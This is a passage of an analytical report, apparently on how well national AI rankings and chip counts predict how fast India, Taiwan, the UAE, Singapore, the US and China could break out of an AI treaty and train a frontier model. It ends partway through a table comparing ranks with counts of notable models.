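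Even then, an extra 300,000 chips would hardly change the national shares in a chip count, because they would be less than 2% of the world's stock, well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 48 days. An estimate of national computing power can therefore be accurate to within two percentage points and still miss an entire breakout, so inspectors would need to check individual sites and chips.

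Dispersed chips distort chip counts and the TOP500 in opposite directions. If a country had 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2,000 separate groups of 50, a chip count would include them all, although they would be too scattered for a large training run. None of the groups would make the TOP500, because 500th place requires about 2.9 petaflops, roughly the speed of 73 H100s. The list would be a better guide to what the country could train tomorrow, but the chip count would be more accurate about what it could train after several months of construction.

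Of these sources, only the TOP500 has test results showing how well the chips within each of hundreds of machines work together. However, most of those machines are not major AI systems, and the ranking test uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses lower precision.

The list would be more useful under an agreement with a very low limit, such as the 10^24 FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. If LineShine performed like 23,500 H100s, it could exceed that limit in about 30 hours. A machine in 500th place, if it consisted of 73 H100s, could do so in about 13 months. Most of the machines on the list would then be relevant, whether they were built for AI or for weather forecasts. Inspectors could start from the site, owner and processor type listed in each entry.

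## India, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates in the rankings

India, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore each place high in at least one ranking. They are also among the countries outside the United States and China that together received only about 18% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022. Their ranks are poor guides to breakout time, each for a different reason.

| Country | Stanford, 2024 edition | Stanford, 2025 edition | Observer, latest edition |
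|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4th | 3rd | 17th |
| Taiwan | Not included | Not included | 16th |
| United Arab Emirates | 5th | Outside the top five | 10th |
| Singapore | 10th | Outside the top five | 3rd |

The training times below are for a run the size of Grok 4's (5×10^26 FLOP) at 40% utilisation. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take twice as long on the same chips.

### Why India is third in one index and 17th in the other

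Stanford's 2025 edition gave India 21.59 points, over four more than South Korea in fourth place. The Observer's index, published at about the same time, put India behind Finland and Taiwan. India rose from seventh to third in Stanford's tool but fell from tenth to 17th in the Observer's.

Much of the difference comes from how the two indexes treat a large population. Stanford's main ranking mostly adds up totals, and a country of more than 1.4 billion people produces a lot of papers, code and online discussion. For 2023, Fattorini and colleagues ranked India first for citations of AI conference papers, second for AI projects on GitHub and third for AI journal papers. The conference citations accounted for 2.9 of India's 25.54 points that year. Without them, India would have dropped from fourth to fifth, just behind the UAE.

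India also came second for the number of social media posts about AI and for its share of the worldwide discussion. In the 2024 edition, these two indicators have a combined effective weight of 3.5%, nearly as much as the 3.7% for notable models. A 16.8% rise in the share of AI jobs in Indian hiring in 2023 also helped, as the indicator for this growth has an effective weight of 2.2%.

The 2025 edition has fewer indicators and different weights, so these figures explain India's fourth place in the older edition better than its third place in the newer one, though the pattern seems similar. India Weekly attributes India's rise to research and development, including papers and patents, and to the talent pillar. India fell five places on policy and governance over the same period.

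The Observer's index also counts research, but it combines totals with intensity, and India's totals are small relative to its population. The effect can be large even though intensity seems to make up only a sixth of the score. In the 2024 edition, Canada came eighth with 26 points. A country with Canada's scale score and an intensity score of zero would have had about 17, the same as the UAE, which loveMONEY's *The world's AI superpowers, ranked* lists as joint 19th. Intensity can't explain why India fell seven places between editions, since its population barely changed. Changes to the indicators and faster progress elsewhere may have contributed.

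India's chips and its experience training models are more useful for estimating how soon it could train a frontier model. Neither treatment of population helps much with that estimate.

### India's chips and its largest known training run

India's best-documented AI chips are in a shared pool run by the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that offers cheap computing to start-ups and universities. Digital India, a government website last updated in November 2026, puts the pool at more than 38,000 GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. A trade-press report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, gives a total of 62,000 after a recent addition, and a target of 200,000.

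These totals may include chips that aren't running yet. By June 2025, India's government had approved the purchase of 34,333 GPUs, but providers had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. The table shows how long the run would take with each number of chips if every GPU were as fast as an H100, though some in the pool are slower and others are faster.

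| Chips | What the number refers to | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 17,300 | Installed by June 2025 | 2.3 years |
| 38,000 | Official total in November 2026 | 381 days |
| 62,000 | Total in the trade press | 233 days |
| 200,000 | Government target | 72 days |

The times also assume that the chips form a single cluster, which they don't. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that 14 companies provide the 38,000 GPUs from data centres in six cities. An average provider would have about 2,700 chips and need 15 years for the run.

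India could move the chips to one site. A cluster of 38,000 H100s needs about 65 megawatts, which is very little for a country whose peak electricity demand is around 250 gigawatts. If construction took four to 12 months, the run would finish about 16 to 25 months after the decision to break out, or about 12 to 20 months with 62,000 chips. These estimates leave out preparation and failed attempts, both of which are likely.

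The largest Indian training run with published details appears to be the one for Sarvam 105B, a language model from the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says that the company trained it entirely in India, on chips from the IndiaAI Mission, using 12 trillion tokens. A standard approximation gives its size:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

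Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Sarvam 105B has 105 billion of them, but it is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of them for each token. The company's smaller model uses 2.4 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. If Sarvam 105B uses about 10 billion, its main training run took about 7×10^23 FLOP, roughly a 700th as much as Grok 4's. Even if it used all 105 billion, the run would have taken less than a 60th as much as Grok 4's.

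The run would also have been just under the 10^24 FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, although later reinforcement learning added an unknown amount. Some countries that rank below India in Stanford's tool have done larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used about 2×10^25 FLOP for a model it released in 2024, around 30 times as much.

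Sarvam 105B is better than its size suggests. Sarvam AI reports that it scores 81.7% on MMLU Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 83.7% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2025. The gap is wider on a test of fixing real software bugs, with 45.0% for Sarvam 105B and 66.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The company designed the model, prepared the data and did all the training itself, using some methods published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. So India has at least one team that could lead a larger project, but the team's known experience is with thousands of chips, while a frontier cluster has 100,000 or more.

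India may have many more chips in commercial data centres. Outlook Business reports that Amazon plans to invest $35 billion in the country by 2030 and that Microsoft has committed $17.5 billion, both partly for cloud computing and AI. If India left an agreement, it might be able to take over those companies' chips, or it might lose access to them.

Third place overstates how quickly India could break out within the next year. That judgement is fairly safe, because only a large, linked and so far unreported cluster would overturn it. Over three to five years, India's engineers, electricity and money would matter more. Third place could then become reasonable if the government reached its target of 200,000 chips and connected enough of them, and the Observer's 17th place might be too low. But India would need to import nearly all of those chips before it broke the agreement. Digital India notes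 that manufacturers make GPUs mainly in one country, which is almost certainly Taiwan.

### Taiwan's 16th place

Taiwan rose from 21st to 16th in the Observer's latest edition, as the Taipei Times (2025) reports. Its results vary widely between sub-pillars:

| Sub-pillar | Taiwan's rank |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 7th |
| Government strategy | 8th |
| Operating environment | 15th |
| Development | 27th |
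| Commercial ecosystem | 30th |
| Talent | 33rd |

Chiou Chyou-huey, who heads Taiwan's Industrial Development Administration, credits the strong results partly to the chipmaker TSMC and Taiwan's server manufacturers. Taiwan News, citing the newspaper Liberty Times, reports that Chiou attributes Taiwan's absence from the top ten to a severe shortage of high-level AI professionals, too few AI start-ups, and a tendency to use AI tools instead of creating new technology.

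The talent score may be somewhat too low, because the index has relied heavily on Western websites for its skills data. But Chiou's account fits the models Taiwanese companies have trained. In 2025, Foxconn, which assembles a large share of the world's AI servers, announced FoxBrain, a language model it had adapted from one of Meta's using 120 H100s. That is useful experience, but Sarvam AI's engineers trained a larger model from scratch on far more chips.

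### What chip production adds to Taiwan's capacity

In normal times, having a chip factory doesn't give a country the use of the chips made there. TSMC makes chips to designs from Nvidia, Google and other customers, who own the chips and ship most of them abroad. Taiwan can therefore make millions of AI chips a year without having a large computing cluster of its own. A high infrastructure score that counts chip manufacturing could easily mislead readers about what AI models Taiwan could train at short notice.

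Taiwan's own machines are fairly small by frontier standards. In May 2025, Nvidia and Foxconn announced plans for a supercomputer in Taiwan with 10,000 Blackwell chips. If each chip performs as well as 2.5 H100s, the machine would need about 19 months for the run. Taiwan has other AI clusters, but this one gives some idea of the scale.

Taiwan's chip factories would be much more valuable in a breakout because the government could seize chips before they left the island. The world's stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, manufacturers added about 11.9 million during the year, or 33,000 a day. Taiwan's factories would make enough chips for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in about three days, and for one of 500,000 in about 15. These averages slightly overstate Taiwan's output because TSMC also makes chips in Arizona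 and China makes some of its own.

Taiwan's government would need more than bare chips to start training a model. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korea, as well as boards, servers, network switches and cooling. Taiwanese companies can do most of this work. Taiwan could probably equip one large cluster from parts already on the island, including servers waiting for export.

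Construction would take most of the remaining time. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, the run would last 29 days, so it could finish about five to 13 months after construction began. The cluster would draw around 850 megawatts, about 2% of Taiwan's peak demand. With 100,000 chips, the whole process would take nine to 17 months. Using more chips shortens the run but makes the job harder for a workforce with little experience of large training runs.

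Taiwan would find it much harder to keep producing chips after that. TSMC's factories depend on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and on imported chemicals and spare parts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch manufacturer ASML could disable its most advanced machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. If ASML did the same in response to a Taiwanese breakout, Taiwan would have to rely on the chips it had already seized.

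Taiwan's rank of sixteenth probably understates what it could do in a year or two if its government were willing to take foreign companies' property, but may overstate what it could do in the first few months. This estimate is much less certain than the one for India because it depends on how many finished chips are in Taiwan on a given day, how quickly engineers could assemble them and whether specialists would agree to help. Taiwan's government would also have a very strong reason not to try, because it relies on American support for its defence.

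### How an export indicator would treat Taiwan

Stanford's tool doesn't include Taiwan, but its semiconductor export indicator shows how an index can misjudge a chip-making country. The indicator uses BACI, a trade database built from United Nations statistics that don't list Taiwan separately, so analysts usually use the UN's "other Asia" category as a substitute. This makes Taiwan awkward to score, though it may not be why Stanford left it out.

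If Stanford added Taiwan to its ranking, the indicator would not capture most of what makes Taiwan important, including its production of nearly all the world's best AI chips. The indicator's customs category covers exports of solar cells and diodes but leaves out processors, as well as complete AI servers, which count as computers.

Adding processors and servers to the export indicator would improve an index of industrial strength, but exports would still be a poor measure of breakout capacity, because a country can't use the chips it ships abroad to train its own models. If Taiwan kept a month's production for itself, its capacity would rise and its export score would fall. A better indicator would count chips in the country where buyers install them, and record production separately as a measure of the ability to replace lost supplies.

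### The UAE in fifth and tenth place

The UAE came fifth for 2023 in Stanford's 2024 edition, with 22.72 points. Up to 5.1 of those points came from the indicators for share offerings and minority stakes. Without those 5.1, it would have scored 17.6, less than Singapore in tenth place. Fattorini and colleagues also mention the UAE's fast internet, its inflow of AI specialists, the gender balance of its AI workforce and its production of AI models.

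The UAE's place in the rankings partly reflects real technical work. Ata, in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* (2026), reports that the World Bank praised the country's Falcon models and its success in attracting talent. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained the largest of these models, Falcon 180B, on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2023. The model uses all 180 billion parameters for every token, so training took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP. That is around five times as much compute as Sarvam 105B took, but less than a hundredth of what Grok 4 took.

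The UAE reached the Observer's top ten a year after that joint 19th place. Its data centre projects had grown quickly during that year. They make the UAE the hardest of the four countries to judge, because foreign companies own or operate so many of the chips.

### Hosted chips and controlled chips

A country hosts a chip if the chip is on its territory. It controls the chip if its government can decide what the chip does and keep it working even if the chip's owner, its manufacturer or another government objects. Breakout capacity depends on control, but national statistics usually record either location or ownership.

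Microsoft runs a large number of chips in the UAE, so the country hosts them without clearly controlling them. The institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon, an American company that could have ended that access at any time. The Emirati technology group G42 paid for a large AI system that the American chip company Cerebras built in California, and used it to train Jais, an Arabic-language model. Owning a machine in California would be of little help to the UAE in a breakout.

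G42 is much closer to the state than an ordinary company is. ABC News' *US ahead in AI innovation, easily surpassing China in Stanford's new ranking* notes that the UAE's national security adviser oversees the company and that Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in it in 2024. Chips that G42 owns and operates in Abu Dhabi are therefore the closest the UAE has to chips it controls. Even these come with conditions, because the United States must approve their export.

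Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 8 Policy and Governance* (2026) separates sovereignty over infrastructure from sovereignty over data, models, applications and talent. A country can be strong in one and weak in another. The UAE has its own models and well-funded institutions, but other countries still have a great deal of influence over its hardware.

### The Abu Dhabi projects and American export conditions

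In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 agreed to build and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate. The companies planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with one in five going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

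The US Department of Commerce issued actual approvals more slowly. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had licences to ship chips equivalent to 81,900 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE, including chips already there. Later that month, the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided that it met strict security and reporting requirements. The British think tank Chatham House describes a broader American policy of exporting AI only to trusted allies. A government that broke an AI agreement would risk losing its status as a trusted ally.

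The next table estimates what these chips could do. It counts an A100 as about a third of an H100 and a GB300 as about 2.5 H100s. For Stargate UAE, it assumes 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the average for the world's stock of AI chips. Newer chips are more efficient, so the true capacity would probably be higher.

| Chips or site | Owner or operator | H100-equivalents | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
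| Microsoft's licensed chips, late 2025 | Microsoft | 26,000 | 560 days |
| G42's authorised purchases, November 2025 | G42 | 88,000 | 165 days |
| First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle | 118,000 | 123 days |
| Full gigawatt of Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle | 590,000 | 25 days |

The rows shouldn't be added together, because G42 could install some of its authorised chips at Stargate UAE. Approvals and construction plans also don't show how many chips have arrived. The length of the run depends heavily on who controls the chips. It would take between five and six months if only G42's chips count and G42 has received all of them, but less than a month if Stargate UAE's full gigawatt also counts.

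### Could the UAE use the chips it hosts?

The government could seize a data centre within hours, since it has police and soldiers nearby and the owners don't. Local companies also build and maintain many of the facilities, so their staff would know how to run the power and cooling systems. Supporters of the hosting arrangement can reply that controlling the building would not be enough to use the chips. OpenAI, Oracle or Microsoft could revoke passwords, delete software and encryption keys, and shut down machines from abroad before the new operators understood the system.

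Wiping the software would delay a breakout but might not prevent one. Engineers with physical access could reinstall publicly available training software if the chips still accepted it. This might take an experienced team weeks with help from the site's former staff, and much longer if the manufacturer had built in a way to lock the chips. The time is hard to estimate, partly because no government is known to have seized an AI cluster of this size.

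Losing access to spare parts would matter less at first. Meta reported about 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s. If each one had permanently disabled a different chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3% of its chips. At that rate, a four-month run would lose about 3%. A seized cluster could probably finish one frontier run without replacements, but keeping the cluster running for several years would be harder.

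Other governments would also have time to respond. They would know where the campus was, and a run on its first 200 megawatts would take about four months even after the new operators had everything working. The draft treaty that recommends putting AI infrastructure in third countries relies on a similar idea, that a host can keep a departing member from using its chips, but this doesn't work if the host itself leaves.

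The UAE's fifth place for 2023 overstated its breakout capacity. Much of its score came from investments that didn't add computing power, and it had trained its largest model on rented chips. Its current tenth place probably overstates what it could do alone over a few weeks, but would understate its capacity over a year if G42 has received most of its authorised chips, or if the government could take over and operate Stargate UAE. Confidence in both judgements should be low until there are better figures on deliveries and better evidence of who can lock the machines.

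### Singapore's third place

Singapore is third in the Observer's latest index, largely because of its size-adjusted scores. WITSA's *The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* (2026) also scores economies relative to population, but puts Singapore below its benchmark for the top quarter of countries on both infrastructure and data.

Sales records can make Singapore appear to have much more AI hardware than it does. Nvidia billed customers there for 18% of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, but said less than 2% of its revenue came from products it shipped to the country. Many international companies handle their purchases through Singapore. If Singapore received 2% of the AI computing power added worldwide in 2024, that would be about 72,000 H100-equivalents. In one cluster, they could finish the run in about 200 days, but several companies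 probably own them and use them at different sites.

Third place almost certainly overstates Singapore's breakout capacity over the next year or two. Later deliveries could have increased its stock of chips, but it would need to import more, and it has little land or spare electricity for a very large cluster. The exact training time is uncertain because there is no good public count of the chips in Singapore, let alone of those its government could control.

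## The United States and China: score gaps and time gaps

The Global AI Index and Stanford's tool both rank the United States first and China second, and counts of AI chips give the same order. Treaty designers also need to know how large the gap is in time. If they assume China would need three years to train a prohibited model when it actually needs eight months, their notice period and inspections will be far too slow.

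### Stanford's scores for the two countries

In the 2024 edition of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, China scored higher than the United States for 2017, but the United States overtook it for 2018. For 2023, Fattorini and colleagues gave the United States 70.06 points and China 40.17. The 2025 edition gives the United States 78.60 and China 36.95 for 2024, according to AffairsCloud's *Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*.

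| Edition | Year scored | United States | China | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 70.06 | 40.17 | 29.89 | 1.7 |
| 2025 | 2024 | 78.60 | 36.95 | 41.65 | 2.1 |

The gap appears to have grown by almost 12 points in a year, but the two editions use different methods. A country that scores 100 on an indicator can't gain more on it, and the United States was already at the top for investment and notable models. Its extra 8.5 points must therefore have come from indicators on which it had trailed, or from changes that made those indicators count for less. Stanford dropped almost half the indicators, which could easily explain much of the rise. The fairest comparison would use the 2025 edition's recalculated scores for 2023.

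Real changes can also widen the gap, sometimes misleadingly. According to Stanford HAI, private investment in American AI start-ups rose from $67.22 billion in 2023 to $285.9 billion in 2025, while investment in Chinese ones rose from $7.76 billion to $12.4 billion. If the lowest-scoring country raised almost nothing, China's score for this indicator would fall from about 11.5 to 4.3 between those years, even though its start-ups raised 60% more.

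The size of the gap also depends on which Stanford score a reader uses. For 2023, the United States had 1.5 times China's score on the Innovation Index (79.20 to 53.08) and 2.2 times China's score on the Economic Competitiveness Index (59.27 to 27.09).

### Why half the score doesn't mean twice the training time

A ratio between two scores has a clear meaning only if zero means "none". Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is the freezing point of water. Similarly, zero on Stanford's scale marks the lowest country on each indicator, and that country may still have engineers and chips. If Stanford added a 37th country with lower values than the others, most countries' scores would rise and the ratio between the United States and China would shrink, even if nothing had changed in either country.

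A training run the size of Grok 4's would take the United States about 145 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. China would also need about 145 days with a cluster of the same size, but about 2.8 years with one a seventh as large. If the 2024 scores measured speed, China would need 2.1 times as long as the United States, or about 309 days. The scores are no basis for choosing among these three times.

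Even the ratio of US to Chinese AI chips can mislead if the training run in question is modest. China received about 10% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, which would be roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would use 6% of that. For a run the size of Grok 4's, China's ability to link enough compatible chips at one site therefore matters more than whether the United States has seven times as many in total.

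The American lead matters much more for larger runs. A run of 10^28 FLOP, ten times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would take about 170 days on 1.7 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. China would have to link every chip it had into one cluster to do this, while the United States would need about 14% of its stock. The United States could run many more experiments beforehand and keep serving customers during the run.

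### How far Chinese models lag behind

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The estimate is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American.

Stanford HAI, by contrast, finds that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, and the test as Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models.

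Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in which the point difference between two players, not the percentage difference, predicts how often one beats the other. If the leader had about 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead was about 40 points, so voters would have preferred its answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage in everyday conversation, but the gap on hard technical work may be different.

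Other recent estimates also use percentages:

- Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports.
- The Chinese state newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3% in October, also a record low.

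These figures can't all belong to one series, because 6% in June can't be a record low if the gap was 2.7% in March. But they all show a small gap that has narrowed. Some of the narrowing may come from the tests. If two models score 80% and 60% on a test and their successors score 98% and 95%, the gap has fallen from 20 points to three, partly because the better model had little room left to raise its score. The weaker model could still be just as many months behind.

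A lag in months avoids that problem, but its length depends on how the analyst measures it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the score of an earlier American one. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in October, and the best American models scored 148 in January and 153 in May. The lag is five months if measured from the May model and nine if measured from the January model. A straight line between the two American models passes 150 in mid-February, which gives a lag of a little over seven months. scaling01 prefers fitting trend lines in this way.

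Epoch AI's figures show how much the conversion from a score gap to a time gap can vary. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, a gap of eight points equals about seven months. But it also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been eight points behind the best closed models and only four months behind. The frontier would have to rise by about 24 points a year for both figures to match. Open-weight models aren't all Chinese, so this is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

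The lag could also grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and a US crackdown on copying from American models.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | American lead | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's total score | 2.1 to 1 | 2024 |
| AI computing power delivered | about 7 to 1 | Since 2022 |
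| Private AI investment | 8.7 to 1 | 2023 |
| Private AI investment | 23 to 1 | 2025 |
| Lag between the best models | 7 months on average | Since 2023 |
| Arena rating of the best models | 2.7% | March 2026 |

The sevenfold American lead in computing power is compatible with a seven-month Chinese lag. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about 15 months behind if compute were all that mattered. The observed lag is about half that, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference, perhaps by giving their best projects a larger share of the available chips, using more efficient methods or learning from American work. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese companies as taking a leaner approach that may give up some performance.

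The investment ratio is the hardest to interpret, because the two countries pay for AI differently. Fudan University points to a footnote about China's government guidance funds in Stanford HAI's report. These funds put about $912 billion into various industries between 2000 and 2023, including an estimated $184 billion into AI. If all the AI money had come in the last ten of those years, it would average about $18 billion a year, more than Chinese start-ups raised privately in 2025. Adding that to China's 2025 figure would cut the American lead from 23 to 1 to about 9 to 1. But the comparison also leaves out what American cloud companies spend on their own data centres, and counting that spending would widen the gap again.

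Some Chinese AI funding is missing from the start-up figures even though it is private. The hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, whose R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI. In Stanford's tool, the United States' lead was largest in 2024, so a reader who followed only the scores would have thought China was falling further behind just as its models were catching up.

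The two results are consistent because Stanford's tool measures much more than the quality of a few leading models. Those models are better evidence of breakout capacity, since they show that a country has teams able to train something close to the frontier. But Chinese developers built them with chips and data that they might lose in a breakout, which weakens that evidence.

### Smuggled, rented and domestic chips

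The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but some get there anyway. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling.

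Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Huang said the company seemed not to want the inspectors to look at some of the boxes, but he still believed that it had not diverted chips to China. His testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, but not of how many chips have been smuggled. If Nvidia struggles to find out what is in its own customers' boxes, the publisher of a ranking is unlikely to be able to count smuggled chips.

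Sales records count a smuggled chip in the recorded buyer's country, so the estimated sevenfold American lead in computing power is probably somewhat too high. If smugglers had brought 200,000 H100-equivalents into China, the true ratio would be about 6.4 to 1 instead of 7.2 to 1.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Older export controls left this route open because they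 covered physical shipments.

The US Department of Commerce moved to close this loophole on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify the end users. The rule also requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

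Smuggled chips would be more useful to China in a breakout than rented ones, because they are on Chinese territory and China would keep them after leaving an agreement. A rented chip in Malaysia can help train a Chinese model today, but the host country or the data centre's owner could cut off access within hours. If Chinese developers trained some of their best models on rented chips, the seven-month lag makes China look closer to training a frontier model independently than it is. If they used smuggled chips instead, the lag is a fair guide, but the official chip count is too low.

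China can also make some AI chips itself, which would matter most after a break with other countries. If its factories could produce 10,000 H100-equivalents a month, they would take ten months to supply a cluster of 100,000. China could keep adding to that cluster under an embargo, while most other countries could not expand theirs. China's actual output is uncertain because Huawei and its Chinese rivals disclose little about it. Stanford's 2024 edition reflects almost none of this production capacity, because its semiconductor export indicator leaves out processors.

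Chinese-made chips also make the national stock harder to use. A single training run normally uses one type of chip, because mixing types slows training and complicates the software. China's 1.7 million H100-equivalents include chips from Nvidia, Huawei and others, so the largest cluster China could assemble quickly is smaller than that total suggests.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

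Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers have the stronger model, the teacher, answer questions or complete tasks, then train their own model, the student, on the results. The technique is common and legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation of American models has spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.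 Alibaba's own researchers later used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

The Shanghai project needed very little compute. If its examples averaged 2,000 tokens, they totaled about 21.5 million. One pass through them with a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 72 billion × 21.5 million, or roughly 10^19, operations. That is a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, so inspectors who looked only for large training runs would miss it. But the researchers started from a strong model that Alibaba had already trained with far more compute, and Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model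 can do or remove the need for advanced computing power.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official works for a government that wants tighter controls, and the other two may have reasons to play down distillation. The published distillation projects are small, but that doesn't settle the question because companies have little reason to publish their largest ones.

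The lag in months measures how quickly Chinese developers match existing American models, but a breakout may require them to build stronger ones. If an agreement prohibited a model that American companies had already built, a Chinese team could learn from its outputs (distillation) while it had access, and would keep the outputs it had already collected. If the agreement prohibited models stronger than any in existence, there would be no stronger model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A team that takes seven months to match a published American model could therefore need much longer to surpass it.

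### What each government could direct at once

Readers can also overestimate the United States. Most American AI chips belong to private companies, and many are already used to serve customers. The US government's own machines are much smaller. Based on the mixed-precision results in the TOP500 section, its three fastest listed supercomputers (El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora) together equal about 118,000 H100s. That is about 1% of the American stock, and the machines are in three different states. El Capitan alone would need almost ten months for a run the size of Grok 4's, compared with about 20 months for China's LineShine. These figures exclude any secret machines the government may have.

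A government would need longer to take over private clusters than readers might assume from the national figures. A company could go to court, and its engineers could refuse to help or resign. Ordinary lawmaking is slow too. A bill to extend export controls to remote access reached Congress in 2025 and has passed the House, but the Commerce Department's rule on the subject came only in November 2026. A president would presumably act faster in an emergency, though nobody knows how quickly a large AI company would comply.

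However, the government might not need to take over anything. If the United States left an agreement, it could lift its ban on frontier training, and companies that wanted to resume would already have the chips, staff and working software. American breakout time could then be little longer than the training run itself. If the companies were unwilling, the seven-to-one lead in computing power would greatly overstate what the government could use in the first few months.

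China's government could probably put more pressure on its companies than Washington could, with less legal resistance, but that doesn't mean it already directs their work. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation without instructing companies to distil American models. Fudan University's analysis finds that American money is concentrated in a few frontier developers, while Chinese industrial policy and guidance funds spread resources across many industries and applications. Chips bought with those resources may be scattered among hundreds of owners. Beijing might get its orders obeyed sooner than Washington would, but still need months to move and connect the chips.

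## How well the rankings predict who can train a frontier model

The United States and China lead both the rankings and the record of who has trained large models. Below them, the rankings match that record only loosely. For example, South Korea was seventh in Stanford's ranking for 2023 but produced more notable models in 2025 than the four countries directly above it combined.

### Rank and notable models

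Epoch AI lists a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, is historically important or is frequently cited. Stanford HAI counts the listed models by country, and credits a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. The table compares the 2025 counts with the ranks in Stanford's 2024 edition and in the Observer's latest index, as reported by Taiwan News.

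| Country | Stanford rank for 2023 | Observer rank | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 1st | 50 |
| China | 2nd | 2nd | 30 |
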